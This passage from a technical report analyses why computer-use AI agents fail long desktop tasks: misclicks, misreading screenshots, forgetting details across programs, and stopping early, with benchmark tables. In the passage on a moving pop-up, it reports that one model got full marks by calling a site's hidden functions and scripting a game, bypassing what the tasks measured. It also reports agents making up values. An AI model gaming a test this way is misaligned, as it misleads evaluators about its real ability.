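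The margin depends on these assumptions. Excel's usual row height of 15 points is 20 pixels on the same display and 13.3 after shrinking, so a 6-pixel error would just stay within the row. Columns leave much more room for error. A default Calc column is about 85 pixels wide, or 57 after shrinking, so the agent would have to miss by 28 pixels to hit the wrong one. A misclick in a spreadsheet is therefore likely to land in the right column but the wrong row, where the number may look plausible.

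Small differences in accuracy per click add up over a long table. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's vertical errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. In the shrunken picture, it would miss the row on about 6% of clicks and have a 70% chance of at least one miss in 20 clicks. With the same 3-pixel standard deviation in the full-size picture, it would miss on about 0.5% of clicks and have a 9% chance of at least one miss in 20.

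An agent can select cell D14 without having to aim at it by clicking the Name Box above the sheet, typing D14 and pressing Enter. The Name Box also shows the address of the selected cell, so an agent that clicks D15 by mistake can notice the error before typing, unless it batches the click with the typing.

### How often agents misjudge the screen

Xie and colleagues tested agents in 2024 and named grounding as one of the main weaknesses. Models working from screenshots struggled to give precise coordinates and made mistakes when unexpected windows appeared. Those models completed very little office work of any kind, so their results are weak evidence of how much grounding matters now.

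For newer models, XLANG Lab's labels for its 500-step runs are more useful. One label covers runs in which the agent misread, missed or could not reliably use something visible on the screen. The table compares the share of runs with this label to the share in which the agent made substantial use of the visible interface, for example by clicking, typing or scrolling.

| Model | Runs with a problem reading or using the screen | Runs with substantial use of the visible interface |
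|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 69.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 61.1% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.5 has by far the fewest screen problems, but it relies on the screen much less than the other models because it does most of its work with code. Relative to how much each model uses the interface, GPT-5.5 does no better than Opus 4.7. This comparison is rough because some runs in the first column may not be in the second.

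XLANG Lab nevertheless concludes that trouble with basic control of the interface is not the main reason agents fail. The two findings are compatible because the label records only that a problem occurred during the run, and an agent can misread a menu, notice the mistake and carry on. The label also combines misreading with misclicking, so it can't be used to estimate how much agents would gain from clicking more accurately.

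Perception seems to make some otherwise easy tasks hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. XLANG Lab attributes this mostly to tasks that need quick reactions or careful looking, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited image. The percentages would fit a group of nine tasks, so a different selection could easily change them.

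### OSWorld-Pro

A simple way to test only a model's pointing accuracy is to show it one screenshot and ask it to point to one element. ScreenSpot-Pro, which Jang and colleagues mention, does this, but it can't measure how a missed click affects the rest of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluated every step of complete runs.

Their benchmark, built at the chip company NVIDIA, has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals. In one task, the agent creates a quarterly business review by building a Calc workbook, adding totals and a chart, writing a report that uses the figures, and putting the chart into a presentation. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones. The tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in the original OSWorld. Some tasks run on versions of Linux that look quite different from Ubuntu.

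People spent more than 5,000 hours adding 67,264 labels to a set of existing runs. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used these labels to choose an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which then graded new runs by 14 models. Each model had up to 250 steps per task.

The table shows some of the results. The columns for clicks, drags and keyboard actions give the share of steps that made progress, counting only steps aimed at a possible subgoal. The drag column also includes other pointer movements.

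| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags | Keyboard | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 5.1 |
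| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 21.2 |

A click can hit the intended button and still make no progress, because the agent chose the wrong button or was checking work it had already finished, so the click column doesn't measure accuracy. The judge is also less reliable at deciding whether a step made progress than whether the agent completed a subgoal. It agreed with people on 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as independent human reviewers did (95.6%). For progress on individual steps, it scored 74.7 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, while the reviewers scored 94.1.

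MiniMax M3 provides the clearest evidence of a pointing problem. Its keyboard actions made progress twice as often as its clicks, and Wang and colleagues saw it miss basic targets, such as the button that closes a window. It needed about three times as many steps per completed subgoal as Opus 4.8, so poor aim probably also uses up its step budget. Kimi K3's clicks made progress just as rarely, but it was weak with the keyboard too, which suggests a more general problem.

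Stronger models rarely made such basic errors. Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.7 on clicks and 33 points higher on drags, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to use the pointer. Yet it completed only three more of the 305 tasks, a difference that could be chance with one run per model. Opus 4.7 may have managed without dragging, or recovered when a drag failed. Pointer accuracy does not seem to be what limits the best models on this benchmark.

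Opus 4.8's results also show that most unproductive clicks do little harm. About six in ten actions in the human-labelled runs were clicks. If the share was the same in Opus 4.8's runs, which averaged 67 steps, the model made about three unproductive clicks per task and still completed more than three-quarters of the tasks.

Some models struggle with unfamiliar desktops. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks built around less common applications but only 10.1% of those on unusual versions of Linux, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 76.1% and 78.5%. On the original OSWorld, where every task runs on Ubuntu's standard desktop, MiniMax M3 scores 75.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker models had mostly seen Ubuntu in training. If so, these models may rely partly on remembering where things usually are, which fails when the layout changes.

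### Misreading, and the limits of reasoning

Tests on visual puzzles separate misreading from misclicking most clearly. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested three leading models on interactive, three-dimensional versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, errors in acting on the screen caused 7.4%, and faulty reasoning caused the rest.

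The share of failures attributed to misreading is probably too high for office work. The most common error was misjudging depth, which accounted for 34% to 46% of each model's failures, and spreadsheets have no depth to judge. Other kinds of misreading still accounted for 11% to 23% of failures, more than errors in acting on the screen.

Misreading still caused 85 of the 129 failures on tasks that gave the model visual feedback on its actions. A new screenshot helps only if the model reads it correctly, and a model that mistook D15 for D14 before clicking may make the same mistake afterwards.

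Misreading caused most of the failures even on some puzzles meant to test reasoning, in which the model has to work out how an object looks after being rotated, folded or cut. *TuringSpace* attributes 35 of the 63 failures to misreading, since a model can't correctly rotate or fold an object it has misread.

More reasoning is therefore unlikely to fix misreading, because a model reasons about what it has taken from the picture. If shrinking has blurred a 3 into an 8, thinking for longer can't restore the lost detail, but enlarging that part of the screen could. Reasoning can still help when the page offers a way to check the reading. An agent can detect a misreading if it adds up the three charges on the hotel receipt and doesn't get $2,353.99, but it has no such check for an employee number.

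*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the others came from failing to infer something the picture only implied. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so asking a second model to check the first may help less than one would expect.

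Models still struggle to read text in some pictures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human visual abilities, the best score for recognizing text was 45.3%, even though the models included GPT-6 Astra. But text recognition was among the hardest abilities in the test, and these benchmarks are not samples of ordinary office screens. They show what kinds of mistakes models make, but are weak evidence of how often an agent misreads a normal inbox.

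### When the screen changes before the click

An agent can read the screenshot correctly, give the right coordinates and still miss if the screen changes before it clicks. This happens in an OSWorld 2.0 task to reserve a suite at a Paris hotel on the travel site TravelHub, where a pop-up offer covers part of the page and keeps moving. In one run, the agent saw the pop-up in the upper right and tried to click its Close button, but the next screenshot showed it in the lower left. After the agent tried again, the pop-up was in the middle right.

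XLANG Lab argues that reasoning cannot make up for the delay between looking at the screen and clicking. Longer reasoning could even make a miss more likely, because a moving pop-up has more time to change position. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 28 seconds per step in the DevicesWorld tests, which is far too slow to click a moving target.

The task is possible, however, since Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 earned full marks by finding hidden functions in the site's code and calling them directly, which doesn't show whether it could have closed the pop-up. It also passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by running a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. These two successes make GPT-5.5 look better at handling fast-changing screens than the evidence shows.

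Only six of the 108 tasks have this kind of continuous movement, and moving pop-ups are rare in office software. A more common case is an inbox where a new message arrives while the agent is thinking and pushes the others down one row, so a click meant for Dana's message opens the one above it. Batching increases this risk because the agent chooses several actions from one screenshot. Searching for the sender or subject reduces the risk because the result depends less on where the message is.

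### Sharper screenshots and zooming

The simplest way to preserve detail is to give the model the screenshot at full size. In the Calc example, rows would be 17 pixels high instead of 11.3, but the image would have 2.25 times as many pixels. In a model that uses one token per 28-pixel patch, a screenshot would grow from about 1,200 tokens to about 2,600. An agent that keeps its latest 20 screenshots, as in MyPCBench, would use about 53,000 tokens for them instead of about 24,000.

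Higher resolution seems likely to fix many misreadings but leave some stubborn ones. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error rates of five series of models to estimate how much error would remain if both model size and the number of image tokens grew without limit. The estimated remaining error was 1% or less for 72% of the fits on perception tasks, and 20% or more for another 20% of them. These estimates go well beyond the sizes that anyone has tested.

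Zooming provides detail only where the agent needs it. Suppose the harness cuts out an area of 640 by 360 pixels and enlarges it to 1280 by 720. Each Calc row is then 34 pixels high, three times its height in the shrunken full screen. A 6-pixel error in the enlarged picture becomes a 3-pixel error on the real screen. To convert a click back to screen coordinates, the harness halves its coordinates and adds those of the area's top-left corner.

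Zooming in adds a step before the click. If clicks made up 27.4% of Opus 4.7's actions, the average in XLANG Lab's count, zooming before every click would add about 87 steps to a typical run without batching. Zooming only for small targets would make more sense. Enlarging an area makes a cell easier to hit, but the enlarged area may leave out the row numbers and column letters that identify the cell. Setting the spreadsheet's own zoom to 200% has much the same effect, and Calc keeps the headers visible, but the agent then has to scroll more.

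### Reading the interface as text

The accessibility tree gives the agent the names and positions of elements, so it doesn't have to work them out from pixels. In the 2024 tests, adding the tree to the screenshot nearly quadrupled GPT-4V's very low score on office tasks, and Set-of-Mark helped slightly more. But the tree lowered its score on tasks with several applications. Xie and colleagues found that the extra information could mislead a model and that the effect varied between models. A long tree also takes up space in the context window.

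*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents make grounding errors even with this text. In the study, eight blind people who use screen readers worked with an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs. The agent used GPT-5, and the researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. Every model received the screenshot and a text listing of the interface.

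GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, the most of any model. Grounding errors occurred in 24.6% of its failed attempts and in 22.6% of failed attempts across all five models. Kodandaram and colleagues count any action that the current interface doesn't support as a grounding error, so the term covers more than inaccurate clicks. Agents invented names for controls, got the type of control wrong, or gave coordinates that didn't match the target element. One agent, asked to protect a Word document with a password, looked for the command under the Home tab instead of Review.

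The listing describes only the current state of the interface, so it doesn't help much when the right control is in a menu the agent hasn't opened. Kodandaram and colleagues counted this problem separately and found it in 21.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts. Agents could choose Word's ready-made narrow margins but often failed to set custom ones, which required opening a dialog and filling in several fields. When a user asked for a table of 15 by 15 cells, agents stopped at the largest size in the visible grid and didn't open the dialog for larger tables.

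Agents also applied procedures from one program to another. In 17.1% of its unsuccessful attempts, GPT-5 relied on a familiar procedure instead of the current interface, for example by treating OneNote as if it were Word. Even a perfectly accurate listing doesn't prevent this if the model relies more on memory than on the listing.

The study doesn't show whether the listing reduced errors overall, because no model worked without it. The models are also older than those in OSWorld-Pro, and participants sometimes stopped giving the agent the kinds of tasks it had failed at before. Still, text doesn't remove the grounding problem. A blind user may also find it harder to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong control.

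### Separate grounding models

Another remedy is to split the work between two models. The main model chooses a target, such as cell D14, and a smaller grounding model, trained on screenshots, finds its coordinates. This could help a main model with poor aim, such as MiniMax M3. The Opus models probably have less to gain, since their completion rate changed little when their aim improved. The grounding model also adds a delay to each click, and it can't correct a misreading, so if the main model chooses D15 by mistake, the agent will still click D15.

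Training a whole agent for screen work hasn't reliably produced a better agent either. UI-TARS, which ByteDance trained specifically to operate interfaces, completed 39.8% of the blind users' commands, well below GPT-5, a general-purpose model. Success also depended on choosing the right command and remembering all its details, so the result doesn't measure only how accurately UI-TARS clicks.

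## Losing information when a task spans several programs

An agent may read a number correctly in one program but not need it until more than a hundred steps later, when it is working in another. By then the number is no longer on the screen, and the harness may have dropped the screenshot that showed it.

To copy Dana's total into the budget sheet, the agent has to find one number, remember it exactly while switching programs, and keep track of what is left to do, such as saving the file. This takes only a few steps. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 requires the agent to do the same with many details in five programs, over a run of 493 steps.

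### The details an expense claim needs

The user in this task attended NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim for registration, flights and accommodation. The agent worked in five applications: the inbox, the bank's website, an expense system called ExpenseFlow, LibreOffice's word processor, which had the policy document open, and the terminal, which it used to prepare attachments. That is about twice the OSWorld 2.0 average of 2.44 applications or services per task.

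The step-by-step account in *OSWORLD 2.0* shows when the agent read some of the details. The last column gives the number of steps between the agent reading each detail and starting the form at step 290.

| Detail | Where the agent read it | Step | Steps until the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare | Policy document | 9 | 281 |
| San Diego accommodation, $1,230.62 | Email receipt | 97 | 193 |
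| Menlo Park accommodation, $2,353.99 | Email receipt | 102 | 188 |
| Employee number 00116802 and cost centre 14700 | Earlier expense report | 139 | 151 |
| Flight and accommodation charges | Bank's website | 249 | 41 |

The agent submitted the claim at step 492, so it needed some of these details later than the table shows. It also had to remember them exactly. The employee number starts with two zeros, and the receipts are in US dollars while the claim is in Hong Kong dollars. An agent that remembers "2,353.99" but forgets the currency or which stay the amount was for can still fill in the form incorrectly.

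The agent filled in five expense lines with amounts it had checked. As described earlier, it lost credit because the location for the daily allowance was wrong and images were missing from the attachments. XLANG Lab cites this run as an example both of forgetting, in which precise details are lost between applications, and of submitting work without checking it. Both explanations may be right, and the result alone can't show how much each contributed. The agent may also have remembered both San Diego and Menlo Park but misunderstood which one the policy meant.

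The agent may have remembered the amounts because it saw them twice, first on the receipts and then on the bank's website. That would fit with forgetting, but the evidence is only one run.

### What stays in the context window

Screenshots take up most of the space in an agent's history. The 493 screenshots of the expense claim would come to about 590,000 tokens, using the earlier estimate of about 1,200 tokens per shrunken screenshot. If the harness sent every earlier screenshot again at each step, the model would process about 122,000 screenshots over the run, counting repeats. If it sent only the latest 20, the model would process about 9,700.

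On MyPCBench, Jang and colleagues kept the 20 most recent screenshots, replaced each older one with a short text placeholder, and kept the full text of past actions. Suppose an agent opens Dana's email at step 10 and sees the total, 4,180. The model still receives that screenshot at step 29. At step 30, it receives only the screenshots from steps 11 to 30, so the total is gone unless a later screenshot also shows it. Under the limit of three observations that Xie and colleagues used in 2024, the total would be gone by step 13.

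The information that survives depends on what the agent wrote. If it read a total in a message and typed 4180 into a cell at step 12, that text stays in the history. If it only opened the message and scrolled, the history contains commands such as click(412, 236) and a scroll, which don't include the total. The agent may have written "the total is 4,180" in its reasoning, but this helps only if the harness keeps old reasoning as well as old actions.

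Batching lets the same number of screenshots cover more actions. Claude Opus 4.8 made nearly five tool calls per step when it could batch them, so 20 screenshots would cover almost 100 of its tool calls instead of 20. But the agent never sees the screens between the actions in a batch, so any information that appeared only on those screens never enters its history.

Under MyPCBench's limit, every screenshot behind the table above would have left the window before the agent started the expense form, including the bank page from 41 steps earlier. Some of the evidence would still have existed outside the window, because at step 274 the agent ran a script that put screenshots of its evidence into three Word documents for the claim. An agent has to reopen such files to see their contents again.

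The original receipt is also still in the inbox, and the agent can reread it in a few steps. Forgetting therefore does the most damage when the agent doesn't realize it has forgotten. Jang and colleagues count 31 failed checkpoints in which an agent made up a value instead of reading it from the source.

Agents can complete some long tasks even when they see only a short window of screenshots. In one MyPCBench run, Claude Opus 4.6 planned an awards event across 10 applications. It met all nine checkpoints in 99 steps, although it could see no more than 20 screenshots at a time.

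### MyPCBench scores by number of applications

Scores fall as a task involves more programs, which is what we would expect if switching programs causes errors. The size of the fall varies a lot between models. The table gives partial scores from Jang and colleagues.

| Applications | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
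| 1 | 59 | 87.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 | 72 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 4–6 | 31 | 79.8% | 61.8% | 32.6% | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| 7 or more | 22 | 67.9% | 54.1% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 28.3% |

Binary completion falls faster, from 66% with one application to 36% with seven or more for Opus 4.6, and from 46% to 14% for Sonnet 4.6. Of the 22 tasks with seven or more applications, Opus completed eight, Sonnet three and GPT-5.5 one.

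As a rough illustration, suppose the tasks in that group involve eight applications on average, and each application after the first makes an agent lose the same proportion of its successes. The loss would then be about 8% per application for Opus and 16% for Sonnet.

Between the second and third rows of the table, GPT-5.5's partial score falls by almost half, while Opus's falls by less than three points. Both models had the same 20-screenshot limit, so the limit can't explain the difference by itself. Jang and colleagues also attribute 105 of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints to stopping before the work was done, compared with 28 of Opus's.

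The length of the runs supports the same conclusion. As the step limit rises, Opus keeps completing more tasks up to 100 steps, while the two GPT models stop gaining by about step 60 and the Qwen models by about step 25. In runs that earned no credit, the GPT models and Sonnet stopped after an average of 22 to 31 steps. A run of 31 steps loses at most its first 11 screenshots, so dropped screenshots probably explain few of these failures. Opus and the Qwen models continued for an average of 52 to 85 steps in their zero-credit runs, so lost screenshots could explain more of their failures.

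### Applications the agent never opened

Jang and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints from all six models into five types. Stopping too early was the most common and accounted for 354 failures. Skipping a required application was next, with 323. In these cases, the agent finished the task without opening one of the programs it needed.

In one such run, the agent archived a chat conversation but never opened the prediction-market site that the task also involved. In another, it visited nine applications but not the restaurant site where it was supposed to make a reservation. In a third, it searched the chat history at length for information about the awards event but never read the file of award categories in the Documents folder.

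When an agent skips a program that the instruction names, it has either lost track of which parts it has finished or decided that it has done enough. Dropped screenshots don't explain the omission, because the harness keeps the requirement in the context window by sending the instruction again at every step.

The count of 323 is approximate. The six models faced 1,191 checkpoints each and met about half of them on average, so they must have missed roughly 3,600 in total. The counts for the five failure types add up to only 884, about a quarter of that. The types also overlap, since an agent that stops too early often skips an application for the same reason. Jang and colleagues say the counts show the general pattern, not precise frequencies.

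The agent may also have consulted some of the "skipped" applications without opening a window. In one run, a Claude model read the user's project tracker entirely through commands, and the judge failed it for never opening the three projects. GPT-5.5 used the command line for 52% of its actions on MyPCBench. When Hu and colleagues used a judge that also read terminal output, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. The original 29.3% comes from one attempt per task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that GPT-5.5's single success in 22 tasks probably understates its ability.

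### Hidden state in OSWorld 2.0

Many OSWorld 2.0 tasks require an agent to recover information that isn't on the screen. XLANG Lab tagged every task with the kinds of challenge it contains, with an average of 2.7 tags per task. Implicit-state inference means working out something that the instruction doesn't state and that has no single obvious source, such as a detail in an old submission or a log. Multi-item state tracking means keeping many rows, events or records correct at once. Conflict disambiguation means deciding which of several contradictory sources to trust.

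When state is implicit, nothing on the screen prompts the agent to look for it. The employee number in the expense claim is a mild case, because the user's request mentions that an earlier report contains personal details. When there are many items, the agent can apply a rule to only some rows, enter a row twice, or forget an exception it noticed earlier. When sources conflict, it can find and remember all the information and still use the wrong version.

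A low score on a task doesn't show that the tagged challenge caused the failure, since the agent may have failed before reaching it. XLANG Lab therefore examined the runs of three models and gave each run one of three labels for each challenge:

- "Handled" means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- "Blocked" means that it reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- "Untested" means that it never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or found a shortcut around it.

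GPT-5.5 handled a task to take a schedule of project defences from email attachments and fit it into a calendar. It added the required events and removed only the personal events that clashed with them. MiniMax M3 was blocked on a task to track many job applicants. It identified the applicants but delivered only one of the expected CVs, missing those that were in emails or behind links and passwords. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and asked the user for a new one. This run counts as handled because it lost credit only through a grading fault.

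From these labels, XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. It also says agents score lowest on challenges involving implicit state, tracking many items, conflicting sources and tasks that change midway, but its own partial scores don't support this.

| Challenge | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit state | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% | 24.4% |
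| Many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 23.2% |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Changes during the task | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% | 17.9% |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% | 24.9% |
| Visual precision | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Editing images, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 15.0% |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.1% | 49.5% | 22.3% |

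The three models score about as well on tasks with implicit state, many items or conflicting sources as they do on the average task. All three do worse on tasks that involve following a tutorial. Binary completion rates also show no consistent drop on tasks with many items. Opus 4.7 completes 11.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 14.0%, compared with 13.9% and 13.0% of all tasks.

The labels and the scores can both be right. Hidden state may well stop many runs, even though agents do not score worst on the tasks that contain it. An agent that gets stuck on hidden state may still earn credit for the rest of the task, and tasks with a lot of hidden state may be easier in other ways, such as needing less precise drawing.

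### Forgetting, not looking, or trusting the wrong source

When a wrong figure ends up in a form, the agent may have forgotten the right one, never looked for it, or found several and picked the wrong one. The trajectory can often show which. If the right figure never appeared in any screenshot or command output, the agent didn't look in the right place. If it appeared early and the agent later searched for it again or entered something else, the agent probably forgot it. If both the right and the wrong figure were available when the agent chose, memory wasn't the problem. Repeating the run with a longer history would be a stronger test, because that should help an agent that forgets but do little for one that never opened the file.

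At least on MyPCBench, the best-supported explanation is that agents don't look for the information. Besides skipping applications, Opus 4.6 completed only seven of the 13 tasks that require a single fact, such as the user's airline loyalty tier, even though these tasks leave little to forget. It completed nine of the 11 tasks that require inferring a habit from many records, such as how much the user usually tips. Both groups are small, but finding a fact is clearly not trivial. Failure to find information was also the most common problem in the DevicesWorld runs where the agent ran out of steps.

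Forgetting is harder to measure. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 128 phone tasks designed to test memory, 115 of which depend heavily on it. In one, the agent gets the details of flats from a property site, looks up company addresses, works out the commutes in a transport app and writes an analysis in a notes app. The information retention rate is the share of required facts that the agent correctly recalls and uses, so an agent that reports two of three headlines scores two-thirds. Liu and colleagues found serious memory problems in all 11 agents they tested, and concluded that agents need some form of short-term memory. But the retention rate also falls when the agent never read a fact, so a low rate doesn't prove that the agent forgot anything.

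Much of the evidence for desktop agents comes from researchers' reading of individual runs. In a talk on *OSWORLD 2.0* in September 2026, project co-lead Mengqi Yuan said that agents read a number near the start and have forgotten it by about step 300. She said this is why they sometimes pass a difficult checkpoint and fail an easy one. This is plausible, but XLANG Lab's labels for agent behaviour have no category for forgetting. The nearest label covers runs in which the agent lost track of the task's constraints, worked on the wrong thing or followed an inconsistent plan, and it applies to between 42% and 82% of runs, depending on the model.

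Hu and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of a lost screenshot. Their restarts, described earlier, began at different numbers of steps after the decisive error, and the agents could see only the last 20 screenshots. Agents that started 25 steps after the error, rather than 20, could no longer see the screenshot of it. The share of cases in which the agent completed the task in at least one of three attempts fell from 25.5% to 18.9% for GPT-5.5, from 23.1% to 9.1% for Kimi K3 and from 7.7% to zero for Opus 4.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent without the screenshot has to work out what went wrong from the consequences.

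The drop looks less convincing next to the results for shorter distances. All three models did best at 20 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 20.1% at both 0 and 15 steps, and Kimi K3 scored between 7.4% and 11.8% at every distance below 20. Their results at 25 steps are therefore close to their usual level. The set of cases also changes with the distance. If losing the screenshot has an effect, this experiment is too noisy to show how large it is.

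Agents sometimes trust the wrong source. Yuan described a task in which the agent has to buy two concert tickets for adjacent seats. Two seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but the page's code shows that they aren't. Hu and colleagues found agents that took records from the wrong year or created events in the wrong calendar application. In the Dana example, a better memory would help the agent keep both the original invoice and the correction, but the agent would still have to realize that 4,310 replaces 4,180.

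### Written notes

The simplest remedy for forgetting is for the agent to write down each fact as it finds it. For the expense claim, a note might read "Menlo Park, 4 nights, total 2,353.99 USD, email receipt, matches bank charge". The note takes a few dozen tokens, compared with about 1,200 for the screenshot, so the harness can keep it for the whole run. Naming the source lets the agent go back and check the details.

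However, the agent has to know what is worth writing down. In the expense claim it read the policy first, so it could have known by step 9 that it would need account codes and proof of each charge. In other tasks, a detail becomes important only after the screenshot is gone. *MementoGUI* (2026), which presents a system that learns what to store, notes that earlier methods leave open what an agent should retain and when it should compress its history. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent misreads 4,180 as 4,130 and writes that down, it keeps the wrong number after losing the screenshot that could have corrected it.

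Developers have started to build note-keeping into both harnesses and training. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness with a task memory and three models trained on long workflows in which later decisions depend on earlier results. All three models improved after this training and a further stage of trial-and-error learning. They learned much more than how to use notes in those stages, so the improvement can't be credited to memory alone.

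An agent can also have the right note and fail to consult it. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) proposes a separate component that delivers stored information when certain events occur and tries to predict what the agent will need next. In the expense claim, opening the form could cause this component to deliver the employee number and account codes.

### Summaries and longer histories

A harness can also replace old screenshots with a running summary. *M²* (2026) does this for web-browsing agents, arguing that adverts and menus fill most of a screenshot and obscure the few elements that matter. It compares the summary to human memory, in which someone might recall only that they clicked the search bar and entered some text. That much detail is enough to avoid repeating the search, but not to fill in an expense claim, which needs the exact amount.

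*AndroTMem* (2026) compared the two approaches on long phone tasks, many of which involve several applications. Full histories filled up with irrelevant screens, while summaries often left out details that the agent needed later. Performance fell considerably with both approaches as tasks got longer. The paper proposes instead storing selected intermediate results, such as an extracted figure or a finished subtask, along with what later steps need them for, much like a structured set of notes.

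*MemU-Bench* (2026) gave agents vague requests that they could fulfil only by recovering details from a user's earlier activity. Simple summaries of that activity helped general-purpose models far more than models specialized in operating interfaces. A memory organized by application raised a combined score for success and efficiency by up to 51.2%. But the benchmark tests memory of what a user did before the task began, so these results may not apply to what an agent must remember during a task, such as a receipt.

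The largest gain in MemGUI-Bench came from long-term memory, which improved agents' learning across sessions by 21.9 percentage points. The agents did better on later attempts by using experience from earlier ones, but this doesn't show that they got better at carrying a number from one application to another.

The other option is to keep everything. Models can now take in far more than 20 screenshots, but *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* points out that a larger context window doesn't ensure that a model uses what is in it. How well a model uses that information depends partly on where the information is and how complex the task is. Longer histories also make late steps slower, as they did for Agent S2.

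### Planners and checklists

In a planner-worker design, one model keeps the plan while others carry out the parts. For the expense claim, one worker could read the receipts and another fill in the form, while the planner holds the list of amounts and codes. Neither worker would need the other's screenshots, and the planner's history would stay short. However, information could still be lost when a worker reports back. If the worker reports "accommodation: $2,353.99" and leaves out the city, the planner has no screenshot in which to find it. XLANG Lab and Jang and colleagues both ran each model as a single agent, so their results don't show whether this design would do better.

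A planner could also keep a checklist of required applications and not finish until a worker had used each one. This would address skipped applications more directly than a longer memory would. The checklist would probably have to be built into the harness, because instructions alone haven't been enough. Jang and colleagues told every agent not to stop until it had produced and verified the requested output, but the agents still skipped required applications.

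## Unnoticed mistakes and stopping too early

On a long task, one uncorrected mistake is enough to fail under binary scoring. A common estimate of the effect of length assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that any failed step ruins the task. An agent then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. If p = 0.99, the chance of completing a 30-step task, about the average run on the original OSWorld, is 74%. For 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0 without batching, the chance is only 4%.

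Small differences in reliability also matter more on long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 4% of 318-step tasks, while one that gets 99.8% right would complete 53%. This would help explain why agents complete most short tasks but fail most long ones, although all the assumptions behind the formula are wrong to some degree.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Agents correct some of their mistakes. If an agent makes a harmful mistake on a fraction q of its steps and repairs a share r of them in time, its chance of completing an n-step task is (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ. With mistakes on 1% of steps, an agent that repairs half of them would complete 20% of 318-step tasks, and one that repairs 90% would complete 73%. In this model, repairing half of all mistakes has the same effect as halving the mistake rate.

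Many mistakes are also harmless, such as Claude Opus 4.8's unproductive clicks on OSWorld-Pro. While building CUA-Recovery, a benchmark for error recovery, Hu and colleagues took workflows with known correct results, introduced one wrong intermediate value at a time, such as a date or an amount, and recomputed everything that depended on it. About a third of the 17,857 changes affected neither the final result nor any check along the way.

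It is also wrong to count steps instead of operations, such as looking up an amount or creating an event. The median workflow in CUA-Recovery has 22 operations, which would take an efficient agent an estimated 85 to 150 steps. An agent that is 99% reliable on each operation would complete 80% of such workflows.

The assumption that checkpoints are independent fails most clearly. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If it had met each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed 20.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but earned no credit on 19% of tasks, which would also be almost impossible if checkpoints were independent.

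This clustering arises partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because one error can make the agent fail several checkpoints, as in the earlier invoice example. The formula shows why small error rates matter, but it can't predict how many tasks an agent will complete.

### Completion by task length

Two annotators estimated how long each of the 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* would take a skilled person. XLANG Lab then divided the tasks into five groups by estimated time. The table shows binary completion with a 500-step budget.

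| Model | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | 163–360 min (17) |
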